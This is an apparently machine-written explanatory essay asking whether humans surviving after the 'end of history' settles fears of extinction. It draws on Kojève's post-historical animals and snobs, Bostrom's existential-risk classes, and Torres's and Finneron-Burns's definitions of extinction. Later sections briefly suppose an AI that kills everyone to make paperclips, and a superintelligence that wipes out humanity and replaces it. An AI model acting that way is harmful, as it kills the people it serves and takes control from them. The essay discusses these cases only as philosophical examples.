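# Would human survival after the end of history settle the worry about extinction?

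## What is a post-historical future, and what is being asked about it?

A post-historical future is one in which humans or their descendants go on living after the struggles that made up human history have ended. Some philosophers influenced by G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831) expected a final political order to bring this about. Since the mid-twentieth century, some mathematicians and philosophers have expected something similar from technology, especially from machines more intelligent than people. Both expectations involve a decisive transition, meaning a change that settles the basic shape of human life for a very long time, and both allow for someone to be alive afterward. Several writers who take the technological version seriously also fear that the same technology could kill everyone, and it is not obvious how the expectation bears on that fear.

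In the phrase "the end of history", "history" means the struggle over how people should live together and who counts as an equal, so important events can still happen after it ends. Suppose that every country has become a liberal democracy, that nobody proposes a rival way of ordering society any longer, and that a laboratory then develops a cure for malaria. The cure is a major event that saves lives. But it gives nobody a reason to think that some people ought to serve others, and nobody takes up arms over it, so history remains finished. *Alexandre Kojève and the Many Ends of History* (Lagerspetz and Roman-Lagerspetz, 2023) also allows for new technologies and changing fashions after the end of history.

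They also point out that the word "end" can mean either a halt or an aim. If some disaster destroyed the human world tomorrow, history would halt without having achieved anything. A process can also have an aim that it never reaches. The thinkers who made the phrase "the end of history" famous used both senses at once, meaning that history stops because it has reached its aim. Biological extinction, the death of every member of *Homo sapiens*, would therefore end history only in the sense of halting it. If humanity left no successors, no post-historical future could follow.

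Hegel used the phrase only once, but Friedrich Nietzsche and Friedrich Engels each argued that his philosophy implied the idea, and criticised him for it. Alexandre Kojève, a Russian-born philosopher who lectured on Hegel in Paris from 1933 to 1939, accepted the implication. He argued that human beings want others to recognise their worth, not just food and safety, and that this desire, for which they will risk their lives, drives history. A master who forces a slave to honour him remains unsatisfied, because recognition satisfies only when it is given freely, so every order built on domination is unstable. Only a state that recognises all its members equally, and whose members recognise one another, can satisfy everybody. Kojève called this the universal and homogeneous state. Once it exists, people no longer have the motive that drove history or, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of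 Philosophy's *Alexandre Kojève*, a reason for war.

Much of this argument is open to doubt. Jean-Paul Sartre and other French philosophers kept the struggle for recognition but dropped its resolution, so the struggle never ends. Moses Rubinstein had objected in 1906 that freedom, which Hegel took to be the aim of history, is the ability to create something new, and that a final state would leave nothing significantly new to create. Lagerspetz and Roman-Lagerspetz agree with Rubinstein about what Hegel meant, but they rightly add that his objection does not refute the thesis as a claim about history itself.

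The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama gave the idea its best-known form as the Cold War was ending. In *Have we reached the end of history?*, Fukuyama (1989) suggested that humanity might be witnessing the end point of its ideological evolution, with Western liberal democracy as the "final form of human government". He thought liberal democracy had won mainly in the realm of ideas. Most readers rejected the thesis, and the title came to stand for the optimism of the period.

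### From a final politics to a final technology

The technological version developed separately. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating progress, which seemed to be approaching a "singularity" beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described how this might happen. A machine that far surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could build a better one still. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make. Good thought it more likely than not that one would be built in the twentieth century, but none was. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that soon after the arrival of superhuman intelligence "the human era will be ended".

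In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) collects these passages and points out a gap in their reasoning. People tend to make the easiest improvements first. If each gain in intelligence is harder to find than the last, the feedback that Good described may weaken and stop. An explosion follows only if intelligence grows faster than the difficulty of improving it.

Good's and Vinge's picture only partly resembles Kojève's. For Kojève, history ends because people have obtained what they were fighting for. In Good's and Vinge's picture, it can end without anyone being satisfied, because human abilities no longer decide what happens. The political and technological endings could also both occur. Bostrom observes that liberal democracy might be the final form of government even if the beings it governs are no longer in a human condition. Fukuyama later worried that technological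 changes to human nature could instead undermine the foundations of liberal democracy, which might restart history.

### Existential risk and the shape of the long future

Much of the vocabulary for the fear also comes from Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) restated the definition so that the extinction must be premature and the potential must be for *desirable* development. A civilisation that achieves a reasonably large part of its potential and then perishes in the heat death of the universe has therefore suffered no existential catastrophe, and Bostrom calls that outcome a success.

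The restated version has four classes, defined in terms of "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

| Class | What happens | An example | Could anyone still be alive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | An engineered virus kills everyone | No |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A stable world regime blocks further technological change | Yes |
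| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of the possible value and that nobody can put right | Machines without consciousness replace biological minds | Yes, in some versions |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good | Hostile extraterrestrials overwhelm a mature civilisation | Yes, in some versions |

"Humanity" here means Earth-originating intelligent life, whatever its species. Bostrom sees no reason to suppose that the biological concept of a species matches what people have reason to value. If human beings changed themselves so much that they could no longer interbreed with people of today, this need not be a catastrophe, and it might be a catastrophe to lose the possibility of such a change permanently. *Homo sapiens* could therefore disappear without "human extinction" in his sense.

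The last column of the table matters for post-historical futures. An existential catastrophe can leave plenty of people alive, and some of them may be content. In 2002 Bostrom sorted the risks differently, into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is a sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into something beyond the human. In a shriek, it does develop further, but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation slowly loses the things people value. Bostrom lists Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as a crunch. In the novel, a world state conditions its citizens to enjoy their assigned places, and hardly anyone struggles over anything. That society is about as post-historical as a society can be, and on this definition it is a disaster of the same general kind as extinction.

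*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, makes two objections to this definition. The first is that it sets the bar too high, since the enslavement of millions or the genocide of a whole people does not count as existential so long as humanity at large can recover. Bostrom had anticipated part of this, writing that to call a risk "endurable" is not to call it acceptable. That answers the objection as far as the word's meaning goes, though a critic could still reply that the choice of word affects where attention and money go. The second objection matters more here. If falling permanently short of a transhuman condition counts as catastrophe, then a glorious technological future becomes an obligation rather than one possibility among others. Fukuyama's world of stable democracies would qualify as permanent stagnation if its technology levelled off for good at a comfortable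 height, yet many people would call that a happy ending. Bostrom does allow for some of this disagreement. He holds that flawed realisation and subsequent ruination rest on value judgements, and that an existential catastrophe is not by definition bad all things considered. However, he defines stagnation in purely descriptive terms.

*The Future of Humanity* offers a second way to classify futures, sorting them into four families by their course over time, regardless of whether they are good or bad. In extinction, humanity dies out and nothing replaces it. (A species can also vanish by turning into something else, which Bostrom treats separately.) In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. In a plateau, development levels off before the human condition changes fundamentally. In posthumanity, the human condition does change fundamentally. Any one of several developments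 would be enough, such as a life expectancy above 500 years, a population above a trillion, or psychological suffering becoming rare. People could live in a posthuman condition even if their biology had not been altered.

Two of these families, recurrent collapse and plateau, become less likely the further ahead one looks. Suppose each cycle of collapse and recovery carries a 1 per cent chance of ending the pattern, through extinction or through a breakout to the posthuman level. The chance that the pattern lasts through 100 cycles is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. Through 1,000 cycles it is about 0.004 per cent. The cycling can go on for ever only if the chance of a break shrinks towards zero fast enough. The same reasoning applies to plateaus, but Bostrom thinks they could last longer, because a very stable political system with strong powers of surveillance might prevent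 change. He also notes that a regime able to hold back technology everywhere for tens of thousands of years might need tools, such as mind control, that would themselves transform the human condition.

Post-historical futures fall within the four families rather than forming a fifth. A plateau or posthumanity could be post-historical if its politics were settled, but either could also be full of conflict. Recurrent collapse presumably could not be post-historical, since every rebuilding would reopen the question of who rules whom.

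### Four things that "compatible" can mean

Suppose an engineer, Marta, believes that history will end with humans living as uploads, which are minds transferred from brains to computers. In Bostrom's description, the procedure starts with scanning a particular brain in fine detail, for instance by slicing it and putting the slices under microscopes. Software then reconstructs the network of neurons from the images, and a powerful computer runs that network. If it worked, the upload would have the original's memory and personality, and could live in a robot body or in virtual reality. Marta thinks that people who live this way will no longer have any reason to dominate one another. When a friend tells her he is afraid that advanced technology will cause human extinction, she replies that she isn't, because by then everyone will be an upload.

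Her reply can mean four things. One reading concerns whether a person can consistently believe both in Marta's future and in a serious danger of extinction. For example, could someone expect uploads while also thinking that an engineered virus may well kill everyone within fifty years? The answer depends on what Marta means by saying that history *will* end as she describes. She may be certain of it, think it likely, or mean only that it will happen if no disaster comes first.

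Another question, about classification, is whether her future is itself a case of what her friend fears. Suppose that everything goes to plan. The last human being with a body dies peacefully of old age, and ten billion uploads carry on. That leaves no members of *Homo sapiens* but plenty of intelligent life that originated on Earth. Marta and her friend could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether humanity has survived. Their disagreement might depend on whether the uploads are conscious, whether they are the same people, or what it was about humanity that he wanted to keep.

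On the third reading, Marta claims that expecting the post-historical future goes with a lower probability of extinction. This could be true because her belief rests on good evidence that humanity will survive, in which case her friend should take that evidence into account. It could also be true because the belief changes what people do. Lagerspetz and Roman-Lagerspetz explain that Kojève thought of Hegel's philosophy in this second way. He held that people who come to see its truth act on it and so bring about the final state. But believing that humanity will arrive safely might also make people careless on the way.

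The last reading is about value, not probability. If Marta and her friend agree that the risk of extinction this century is one in ten, does her picture of what comes afterwards make that risk matter more or less? The size of the future depends on the form that survival takes. Bostrom gives lower bounds of 10<sup>34</sup> years of biological human life in the accessible universe and 10<sup>54</sup> years of subjective experience if minds run mainly on computers. By that measure, Marta has far more to lose than someone who expects humans to stay as they are. But how much she has to lose also depends on the chance that a later catastrophe would destroy that future anyway. And if she values humanity for its striving, she expects that to end even if humans survive.

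The four answers need not agree. Marta may be consistent and have good evidence for her forecast, and her friend may accept it. But if he does not count uploads as survivors, her forecast means that what he fears will happen.

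## What becomes of human beings after history, according to Kojève?

Kojève wrote that Man disappears at the end of history, but also that human beings go on living afterward. He explained how both could be true in a 1946 footnote to his lectures on Hegel. He later decided that the footnote contradicted itself and, after a visit to Japan, added a longer one for the second edition. The English translation, *Introduction to the Reading of Hegel* (Kojève 1969), prints both notes. Philosophers still disagree about how seriously he meant them.

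### The disappearance of Man

Kojève uses "Man", with a capital letter, for a being that refuses to take the world as it finds it, rather than for a species. He calls this refusal negating the given, and it requires action as well as thought. Kojève observes that someone can keep claiming he can walk through a wall and will meet no resistance until he tries. A farmer who drains a marsh negates the given, and so does a slave who takes up arms against his master. In Kojève's view, an animal belongs to nature and leaves it essentially unchanged. If people ever had nothing left to fight over or transform, they would stop being Man in this sense, though their bodies would work as before.

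In the 1946 note, Kojève says that the natural world would stay what it always was and Man would remain "alive as animal", in harmony with nature, so the end of history would be neither a cosmic nor a biological catastrophe. Wars and bloody revolutions would cease. Philosophy would too, because people who no longer changed in any essential way would have no reason to revise the true principles by which they understand themselves. Art, love, play and everything else that makes people happy could continue indefinitely. He compares this condition to Marx's "realm of freedom", where people have mastered nature, recognise one another without reservation and work as little as possible.

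Kojève denies that the end of history is a cosmic catastrophe or a biological one, but only the second denial distinguishes it from extinction. As he remarks a few pages earlier, nature existed before Man and will exist after him, so even a virus that killed everybody would not be a cosmic catastrophe. The second denial shows only that the end of history and extinction are different ideas. Kojève is explaining what the end of history consists in, and he gives no reason to think that a biological catastrophe won't happen as well.

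### Birds' nests and the language of bees

In the Japan note Kojève calls his earlier text ambiguous, "not to say contradictory", because of its treatment of art, love and play. If the survivors are animals, their art must be animal art. They would build as birds build nests and spiders spin webs, and give concerts as frogs and cicadas do. He also withdraws the word "happy". These creatures would have plenty of everything and be content with it, but only by definition. A well-fed cat is content in this way, without having compared its life with other lives and judged it good.

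Speech would disappear too. Members of *Homo sapiens* would react to sounds and signs by conditioned reflex, and their conversation would resemble the so-called language of bees. In 1946 Kojève had held that philosophy would end because its search was over, which seemed to mean that people would have the wisdom they had sought. He now saw that wisdom would disappear as well, since it requires someone who can put it into words. This is a serious problem for his whole theory, because he thought the goal of history was for human beings to understand themselves. If reaching that goal turns them into speechless animals, billions of contented people may survive without any of them knowing that history has reached its goal.

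The correction follows from Kojève's own definitions, but those definitions are open to challenge. He allows for two ways of living, either opposing the world or merging with it as a bee does. Much of ordinary life seems to fit neither. A woman who opposes nothing can still write a string quartet, know that the slow movement is better than the finale, and tell a friend why. If she counts as human, the end of struggle doesn't by itself turn anyone into an animal, and Kojève didn't need the example of Japan to find an exception.

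For about ten years, Kojève believed that the return to animality had already begun. He recalls that by 1948 he had concluded that Hegel was right to see the end of history in the Battle of Jena, where Napoleon defeated the Prussians in 1806. In his view, humanity's vanguard had reached its limit there, and everything since had only spread the result to other countries. Between 1948 and 1958 he made several trips to the United States and the Soviet Union. The Americans struck him as having reached the final stage of Marx's communism, since practically all of them could have whatever seemed good to them without working harder than they felt like. He saw the Russians and the Chinese as Americans who were still poor. He believed that the American way of life, which he considered an animal's life, was the future of all humanity.

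### Why a snob is not an animal

Kojève visited Japan in 1959 and, by his own account, radically changed his mind. As he tells it, Japan had lived for almost three centuries without civil or foreign war, after Hideyoshi ended feudalism and his successor Ieyasu closed the country off. The nobles had stopped risking their lives, even in duels, but had not begun to work. In Kojève's theory, fighting and work were the two activities that made people human, yet he found the nobles' existence "anything but animal".

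Kojève decided that snobbery had kept the Japanese human. He meant living by rules of form that no longer serve any social or political purpose, as in Noh theatre, the tea ceremony and flower arrangement. A tea host who spends years learning how to hold the bowl restrains his natural inclinations in order to do it correctly. Kojève describes this as detaching "form" from "content". The snob sets himself apart from his own animal side and from other people, but he does not try to change the world, as people in history did when they opposed it. Kojève expected contact between Japan and the West to make Westerners, including Russians, more Japanese.

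Snobbery also preserves the desire for recognition behind the old struggle. Stoekl (1994) points out in *'Round Dusk* that a snob wants other people to notice him, whereas the contented animals of 1946 could pursue their pleasures alone. In seeking recognition, people had always wanted things without practical use. Farrés Juste (2018), in *De vuelta al fin de la historia*, mentions a medal and an enemy's flag, which have no biological value but which people want because others want them. In Kojève's Japan, people still want recognition but no longer kill one another for it.

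The example has two problems. The first is that Japan was not a society of equals. Kojève admits that the finest forms of snobbery belonged to the nobles and the rich, and that economic and political inequalities persisted. A country of lords and peasants is not the universal and homogeneous state, so by his own theory history had not ended there. Japan did have a long peace, and the most Kojève could learn from it is that a long peace need not turn people into animals.

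The other problem, which Stoekl raises, is that the Japanese were supposedly living after history a hundred years before Hegel's birth, so they needed neither Hegel nor the history he claimed to complete. Kojève holds that history makes people human, and that there is no real history without memory of it. If so, Stoekl argues, people whose refined rituals owe nothing to history are no more human than the bee-like creatures. Kojève could answer that a person is human as long as he still opposes himself to something, as the snob does. But he had defined Man by an opposition that transforms the world, and he never explains why the snob's opposition, which transforms nothing, should also count.

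### Nietzsche's last man

Allan Bloom, who edited the English translation, was not convinced either. In his introduction, he raises the suspicion that the citizen of the final state is Nietzsche's "last man". In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, the prophet Zarathustra describes this figure to a crowd to disgust them. The last men have given up everything difficult. They keep warm, make up their quarrels quickly, all want the same things, and say that they have invented happiness. The crowd likes the idea and asks Zarathustra to turn them into last men. Fukuyama put the figure into the title of his 1992 book, *The End of History and the Last Man*. Lagerspetz and Roman-Lagerspetz note that people usually leave out that half of the title, and that Fukuyama himself was not fully happy with his conclusion.

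The last man most resembles the Americans whom Kojève thought he had seen before 1959, who had what they wanted and did no more work than they felt like doing. But he doesn't quite match either of Kojève's post-historical beings. He talks and thinks himself better off than his ancestors, so he is not like a bee. He also avoids effort, so he wouldn't spend years on a tea ceremony.

Zarathustra says that the last man lives longest and that his kind is as hard to exterminate as a flea beetle, so "last" does not mean that humanity is about to die out. Zarathustra is appalled that these people will survive, which makes Nietzsche's fear almost the reverse of a fear of extinction. Someone can share this disgust and still dread extinction, because it would also end any chance of the higher human being Zarathustra hopes for.

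### What extinction would destroy

Kojève concludes from Japan that, since no animal can be a snob, there would be no final annihilation of Man "as long as there were animals of the species *Homo sapiens*" to act as the natural support for what is human. Read strictly, this means that if people go on living as snobs, the survival of the species is sufficient to keep Man in existence. It doesn't follow that Man would be gone if the species were.

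That conclusion needs another premise, which Kojève supplied at the beginning of his lectures. In a passage Farrés Juste quotes, he says that human reality can arise and maintain itself only inside a biological reality, an animal life. A being needs an animal's desires to become self-conscious, though those desires are not enough on their own. Given this premise, post-historical people can remain human only while they have living bodies.

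The same dependence appears in Kojève's story of how Man began. Two combatants fight for recognition, and each must be willing to risk his life to rise above the animal's desire to preserve itself. But the loser has to survive, as Farrés Juste notes, because if he dies, the winner has nobody to honour him. So from the start, being human involves valuing something above one's life, but it also requires staying alive.

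The two notes therefore differ on what extinction would destroy. Suppose that history ends in 2100 and a pandemic kills everyone in 2200. According to the 1946 note, Man has already been gone for a hundred years, and the pandemic kills the animals he left behind. Their deaths may still be terrible, since they would otherwise have gone on being content. According to the Japan note, the pandemic destroys Man himself, who survived the end of history by becoming a snob. Kojève's change of mind therefore implies that extinction would destroy more than he had previously thought, though he doesn't remark on this in the note.

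Living bodies are not enough, however, because Kojève adds that an animal in harmony with nature is "in no way human". If the snobs gave up their ceremonies and settled into comfort, Man would disappear without anyone dying, which is one form of what this report calls normative extinction. The passage that Farrés Juste quotes also requires only an animal life, without naming a species, so a species descended from ours might also count as human if it kept up the ceremonies. Marta's uploads would have no animal life, so on a literal reading of Kojève they could not be human even if they performed the same ceremonies.

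### The promise of complete security

If Man depends on the survival of a species, it matters how safe that species is. Kojève mentions this once, in brackets, where he writes that post-historical animals will live amid abundance and "complete security". He gives no argument for it, though his theory contains the beginnings of one, because people who already recognise one another as equals have lost their main motive for war. At best, this rules out wars over recognition once the final state covers the whole world. It would not protect them from a new virus, an asteroid, or an accident with a weapon built before the peace.

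The argument became weaker still in 1948, when Kojève moved the end of history back to 1806. This placed both world wars after it, and he said their only effect was to bring backward provinces into line with the most advanced European positions. If history was already over when tens of millions of people died in those wars, then its end does not guarantee anyone's safety. Kojève could consistently reply that security comes only when every country has caught up, but then all the danger would lie in the catching up, and he offers no reason to believe that humanity will survive it.

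Japan does not help Kojève here. Its peace depended on isolation, which ended after American warships arrived in 1853, and within a hundred years it had fought several foreign wars. One of Kojève's own examples seems to come from the last of these. He writes that any Japanese person is in principle capable of a "gratuitous" suicide out of pure snobbery, and that an aeroplane or a torpedo can take the place of the samurai's sword. Stoekl takes this as a reference to kamikaze pilots. The example is unsettling in a description of secure people. A contented animal has no reason to throw its life away, but Kojève's snobs are human partly because they would do so for the sake of form. That trait is not obviously reassuring in people who also have weapons of mass destruction.

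Neither note mentions nuclear weapons, although Kojève wrote the earlier one the year after the bombing of Hiroshima. He considered them at least once, in a confidential memorandum that he wrote in September 1957 after a trip to Moscow and read to his colleagues in the French government. According to Jacobs (2023), in *Introduction to Alexandre Kojève's "Moscow, August 1957"*, he judged the Soviet Union to be militarily superior to the United States and thought that, from the Russian side, a long-term agreement was inevitable. He thought the Americans, by contrast, benefited from prolonging the nuclear arms race because it did less damage to their standard of living. This is an economic consideration, and Jacobs mentions no discussion of what would happen to people if the two sides used the weapons.

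A letter Kojève wrote two years earlier, in May 1955, to the German jurist Carl Schmitt may help to explain this. He said that communist and anti-communist Russians wanted the same thing, "to live well and peacefully". The Soviet leaders disagreed only about how fast to get there. In Jacobs's account, he concluded that such a disagreement was not political and called only for an administration, not for war or revolution. Even if he was right, and the same was true of Washington, two administrations with identical aims and large nuclear arsenals could still destroy each other because of a faulty radar.

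### How seriously Kojève meant it

Some readers take the notes as a forecast. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kojève presented the United States as the economic model for the post-historical world as early as 1948, and expected the capitalist West to win the Cold War by economic rather than military means. He predicted the winner well, but he was not estimating the chance that everyone would lose. The Cold War could have been extremely dangerous and still have ended as he expected.

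In *Romantic bureaucracy*, Groys (2016) also takes Kojève's theory seriously, but he emphasizes maintenance. Philosophers tried for centuries to persuade people and failed. After history, as Groys reads Kojève, they stop trying and build a state that works, as a car works whether or not its passengers accept the physics behind it. Everyone else adjusts to that state. The philosopher becomes a Sage, who is more like a technician than an original thinker and keeps the system's language running smoothly. This reading fits Kojève's own career, since he became a civil servant after the Second World War and helped to plan the Common Market. It also leaves more room for worry about extinction than the notes do, because machines break down and a good technician doesn't assume that they are completely secure.

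Another possibility is that Kojève was joking. Farrés Juste cites the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, who found it impossible to tell absolute seriousness from equally absolute irony in the Japan note. Farrés Juste himself finds the irony strongest in the claim that the United States, the leading capitalist power, had achieved Marx's communism. He also quotes the American philosopher Stanley Rosen, who thought Kojève's teaching left him unable to decide whether he was an administrator of automata or a potential Japanese snob. If the notes are satire, their target would be a society that has made itself safe and has nothing left to say. The phrase "complete security" would then be part of the satire, and nobody should take comfort from it.

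Farrés Juste's interest is ethical. He asks what it would mean for something human to survive the end of history, and he treats the snob's existence as a form of life. On this reading, the Japan note describes how a person might live well once there is nothing important left to win. Someone could hold this ideal and still think extinction is likely, because it is not a prediction. They would also have a reason to mind extinction, since only living people can practise the ideal.

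The text gives some support to each of these readings. Kojève dates his changes of mind and says which journeys caused them, as someone weighing evidence would. But he is surely trying to provoke when he puts the communist revolution in China on a level with self-determination for the Papuans. Which reading is right matters less to the question of extinction than one might expect. Kojève published the passage about human reality needing an animal life in January 1939, twenty years before he went to Japan, and it shows no sign of irony. So his claim that human reality depends on living bodies stands even if the rest is a joke. The promise of security has no such support, and even if Kojève meant it sincerely, he gave no argument for it.

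## If humans turn into something else, has humanity gone extinct?

Kojève thought that nothing could be human without an animal life, but he didn't say that the animal had to be *Homo sapiens*. If humans changed so much over the next ten thousand years that biologists would classify them as a different species, Marta's friend would have to decide whether this was the extinction he feared.

### How a species can disappear without dying out

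The dodo disappeared because the last dodos died without leaving any young. A species can also disappear when its whole population changes over many generations, until biologists class the later members as a new species. They call this pseudoextinction, or phyletic extinction. The old species no longer exists, but its members kept having young and its line of descent continued.

Whether one species has turned into another, which is called pseudoextinction, is partly a matter of convention. A palaeontologist with a continuous series of fossil shells may give the oldest and youngest different species names because they look so different, even though the shells in each layer are almost identical to those in the next. If a colleague later puts them all under one name, the series no longer counts as a pseudoextinction, though nothing about the animals has changed.

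A species can also split. Polar bears descend from brown bears, which still exist. If brown bears died out tomorrow, that would be an ordinary extinction, even though they had given rise to another species. The same could happen to people if half of humanity edited its genes so heavily that it became a new species, and the other half then died out. There would be a last *Homo sapiens* and a date on which that person died, whereas there would be neither if everyone changed together.

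### Six kinds of human extinction

The philosopher Émile Torres, who has written a history of the idea of human extinction, distinguishes six kinds: demographic, phyletic, terminal, final, premature and normative. If a pandemic killed everybody, the human population would fall to zero, which is demographic extinction. This might not be permanent, because a machine in a sealed laboratory could thaw frozen embryos a century later and raise the children. If nothing like that ever happened, the extinction would be terminal, which Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, explains as the species disappearing for ever, like the dinosaurs and the dodo. If humanity also left no successors, the extinction would be final.

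Torres counts anything that comes after humanity as a successor, however unwelcome it is. So if a machine released the virus and outlives its victims, their extinction is terminal but not final. But in a comment on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a commenter who wrote a survey on the subject uses "terminal extinction" only for cases without successors, which would be final extinction in the terms of Torres's article. The commenter also describes phyletic extinction as *Homo sapiens* becoming a new posthuman species. For example, parents might edit their children's genes a little in each generation until their descendants were a new species.

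Extinction is premature if it happens before humanity has achieved something it should have achieved, so whether it is premature depends on the goal. A physicist who hopes that people will complete a theory of the universe would call extinction in 2100 premature if the theory was still unfinished, but might not if they had completed it in 2090. Bostrom's definition of existential risk contains a condition of this kind, with technological maturity as the goal.

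In normative extinction, humanity has successors, but they lack something they ought to have. Torres imagines a world exactly like ours, except that the people who write poetry, play music and go to bars have no experiences. If machines that also had no experiences replaced humanity, many people would say that nothing of value was left. Torres borrows another example from the literature on AI risk, in which someone tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible. It kills everyone to use the atoms in their bodies, and so becomes a successor that does nothing but make paperclips.

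One event can belong to several of these kinds. The paperclip disaster is demographic, terminal and normative extinction at once, and nearly everyone would call it premature. A census could establish that humans had died out, but not that the extinction was normative, because that depends on what was valuable about humanity.

### What "humanity" might mean

Torres mainly distinguishes ways humanity could end, while Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, asks what humanity is. The dictionary defines it as all human beings, so humanity goes extinct when the last one dies. She grants that this definition is easy to apply but doubts that it captures what people care about, and she tests it on several cases.

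In one of them, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman. They can feed themselves and have children, but they cannot rebuild the population. The species still exists, yet Finneron-Burns suspects that people who work to prevent extinction would not be reassured that a few happy people had survived. In another case, which she calls the Stupid Virus, an infection takes away everyone's ability to reason. People can no longer use complex language, make art or do science, though they are still *Homo sapiens*. Kojève described a similar change, but caused by the end of history instead of a virus. In a third case, everyone's life is wretched, perhaps because of a totalitarian world government.

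She takes a further example from the philosopher Johann Frick, who imagines successive generations that each start from scratch, not knowing that earlier ones existed. Frick says the species survives in this story but much of what we mean by "humanity" does not. If he is right, humanity involves memory and the connections between generations.

The word "humanity" is also ambiguous in Frick's argument. He thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake, but he wants to deny that this obliges anyone to make the population as large as possible. So he says that one can cherish something without wanting more instances of it. Finneron-Burns asks what the instances are. If they are individual people, then someone could cherish people, decline to create any more, and let the species die out, which Frick does not accept. If one cherishes humanity as a whole, there is only one instance. She compares it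 to a forest. Someone who wants to preserve a forest needn't plant other forests, but does have to plant new trees as the old ones die. It is unclear how many trees make a forest or how many people make humanity.

These cases suggest that humanity might consist in what humans can do, such as reasoning, making art and science, responding to moral reasons and living well together. These abilities are plausibly what makes human extinction worse than the loss of another mammal. But on this definition, humanity could continue without any humans, for example in uploads or a conscious AI that did science and enjoyed music. Finneron-Burns thinks this goes too far. She concludes that humanity is human bodies *with* reason, culture and flourishing, so losing either the bodies or the abilities would end it.

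To explain why the bodies should matter even if a machine could do everything that a person with a body does, she borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams. He distinguished between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to us. Whether humans or robots write the symphonies may not matter from the universe's point of view, but it may matter to us because we feel kinship with our own kind.

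Two parts of her definition seem doubtful, the first being the requirement that humanity flourish. If a tyranny made everyone on Earth miserable for two hundred years and then fell, her definition would apparently imply that humanity went extinct and came back, although the same families lived through it all. She could reply that only permanent misery counts, but then nobody living under the tyranny could know whether humanity still existed without knowing whether the misery would end. It seems better to say that humanity went on existing in a terrible state. Finneron-Burns herself points out, when she discusses Frick, that flourishing could give humanity its value without being part of what humanity is.

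The other doubtful part is kinship, which can extend beyond human bodies. A man might feel closer to an upload that remembers growing up with him than to a stranger on another continent. Parents of a gene-edited child would presumably feel that the child was theirs. If bodies matter only because of kinship, the case for excluding these successors is much weaker than the case for excluding an AI with no human relatives.

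### Six futures compared

When people say that humans will survive the end of history, they have various futures in mind, and whether these count as extinction depends on the definition. In the table, "gene-edited descendants" means that the whole population has changed and no *Homo sapiens* remains. The last column uses Torres's idea of normative extinction, extended to count later generations of our own species as successors. Without that extension, Kojève's animals could not be a case of normative extinction.

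| Future | Is *Homo sapiens* gone? | Is humanity extinct on Bostrom's definition? | Is humanity extinct on Finneron-Burns's definition? | Is it normative extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kojève's contented animals | No | Arguably, since speechless animals hardly count as intelligent life | Yes, because they lack reason and culture | Yes, for anyone who values speech or reason |
| Gene-edited descendants | Yes | No, if they are still intelligent | Yes, if a human body must belong to *Homo sapiens* | Only if the editing removed something that matters |
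| Uploads living beside biological humans | No | No | No, if the biological humans flourish | No, if those humans keep what matters |
| Uploads after the last biological human | Yes | No | Yes | Depends above all on whether uploads are conscious |
| AI successors with no humans | Yes | No, if the AI counts as intelligent life | Yes | Depends on what the AI is like |
| Unchanged humans kept by machines | No | No | Not if they flourish | Depends on whether running their own affairs is part of what matters |

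None of the six futures is final extinction, because somebody or something remains in each. Even a future containing only paperclips and the machine that makes them avoids it, so final extinction is a poor test for post-historical futures.

Bostrom's definition, "Earth-originating intelligent life", more readily includes gene-edited people, uploads and AI than the biological one does. But it is stricter about Kojève's animals, who belong to the right species but may not be intelligent enough to count. So Marta's friend can't just choose the stricter definition to be safe, because which one is stricter depends on the future he is considering.

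Finneron-Burns's definition is the most demanding, since it requires both the species and the abilities. The two rows about uploads illustrate a drawback. On this definition, humanity exists while biological humans and uploads live side by side. But suppose the humans dwindle, without violence, to a few thousand, then a few dozen, and finally one old woman, while the uploads go on writing novels and arguing about them. Humanity then ends at some point, probably before the old woman dies, since a few dozen people could hardly sustain a culture of their own. On Bostrom's definition, humanity has not ended. Many people will feel that something has been lost, but less than if the novels had stopped too. Neither definition can account for this, because each treats extinction as all or nothing.

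The row about AI successors is the biggest problem for Bostrom's definition. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), Torres gives a minimal definition under which human extinction has occurred if there were instances of "humanity" at one time and none at some later time. The absence need not be permanent, so this matches demographic extinction. Suppose a superintelligent AI kills every person on Earth. The AI is intelligent and originated on Earth, so by Bostrom's definition it is an instance of humanity, and humanity has not gone extinct. Torres says the event would be more like genocide than omnicide, the murder of everyone.

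The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use a narrower definition that avoids some of this. Torres reports that they apply "human" to *Homo sapiens* and to any descendants, biological or not, with at least comparable moral status. A paperclip machine with no inner life would presumably fail that test. A conscious AI might pass it if it counts as a descendant, but it isn't obvious what would make it one. Engineers may have built it and trained it on human writing, but that doesn't seem sufficient, since a library also contains human writing and isn't considered a descendant.

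Bostrom could partly answer this by classing the paperclip case as an existential catastrophe, namely a flawed realisation. A harder case for him is an AI that kills everyone and then builds a wonderful civilisation. Eight billion people would have died, but under his definition this would not count as human extinction, and perhaps not as an existential catastrophe either. He could still condemn the killing as mass murder, but a reader who took "no existential catastrophe" to mean that things had gone well would be badly misled.

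In the last row, machines keep humans who are biologically unchanged. This raises the separate problem of disempowerment, which a later section discusses.

### Who wants humanity to survive?

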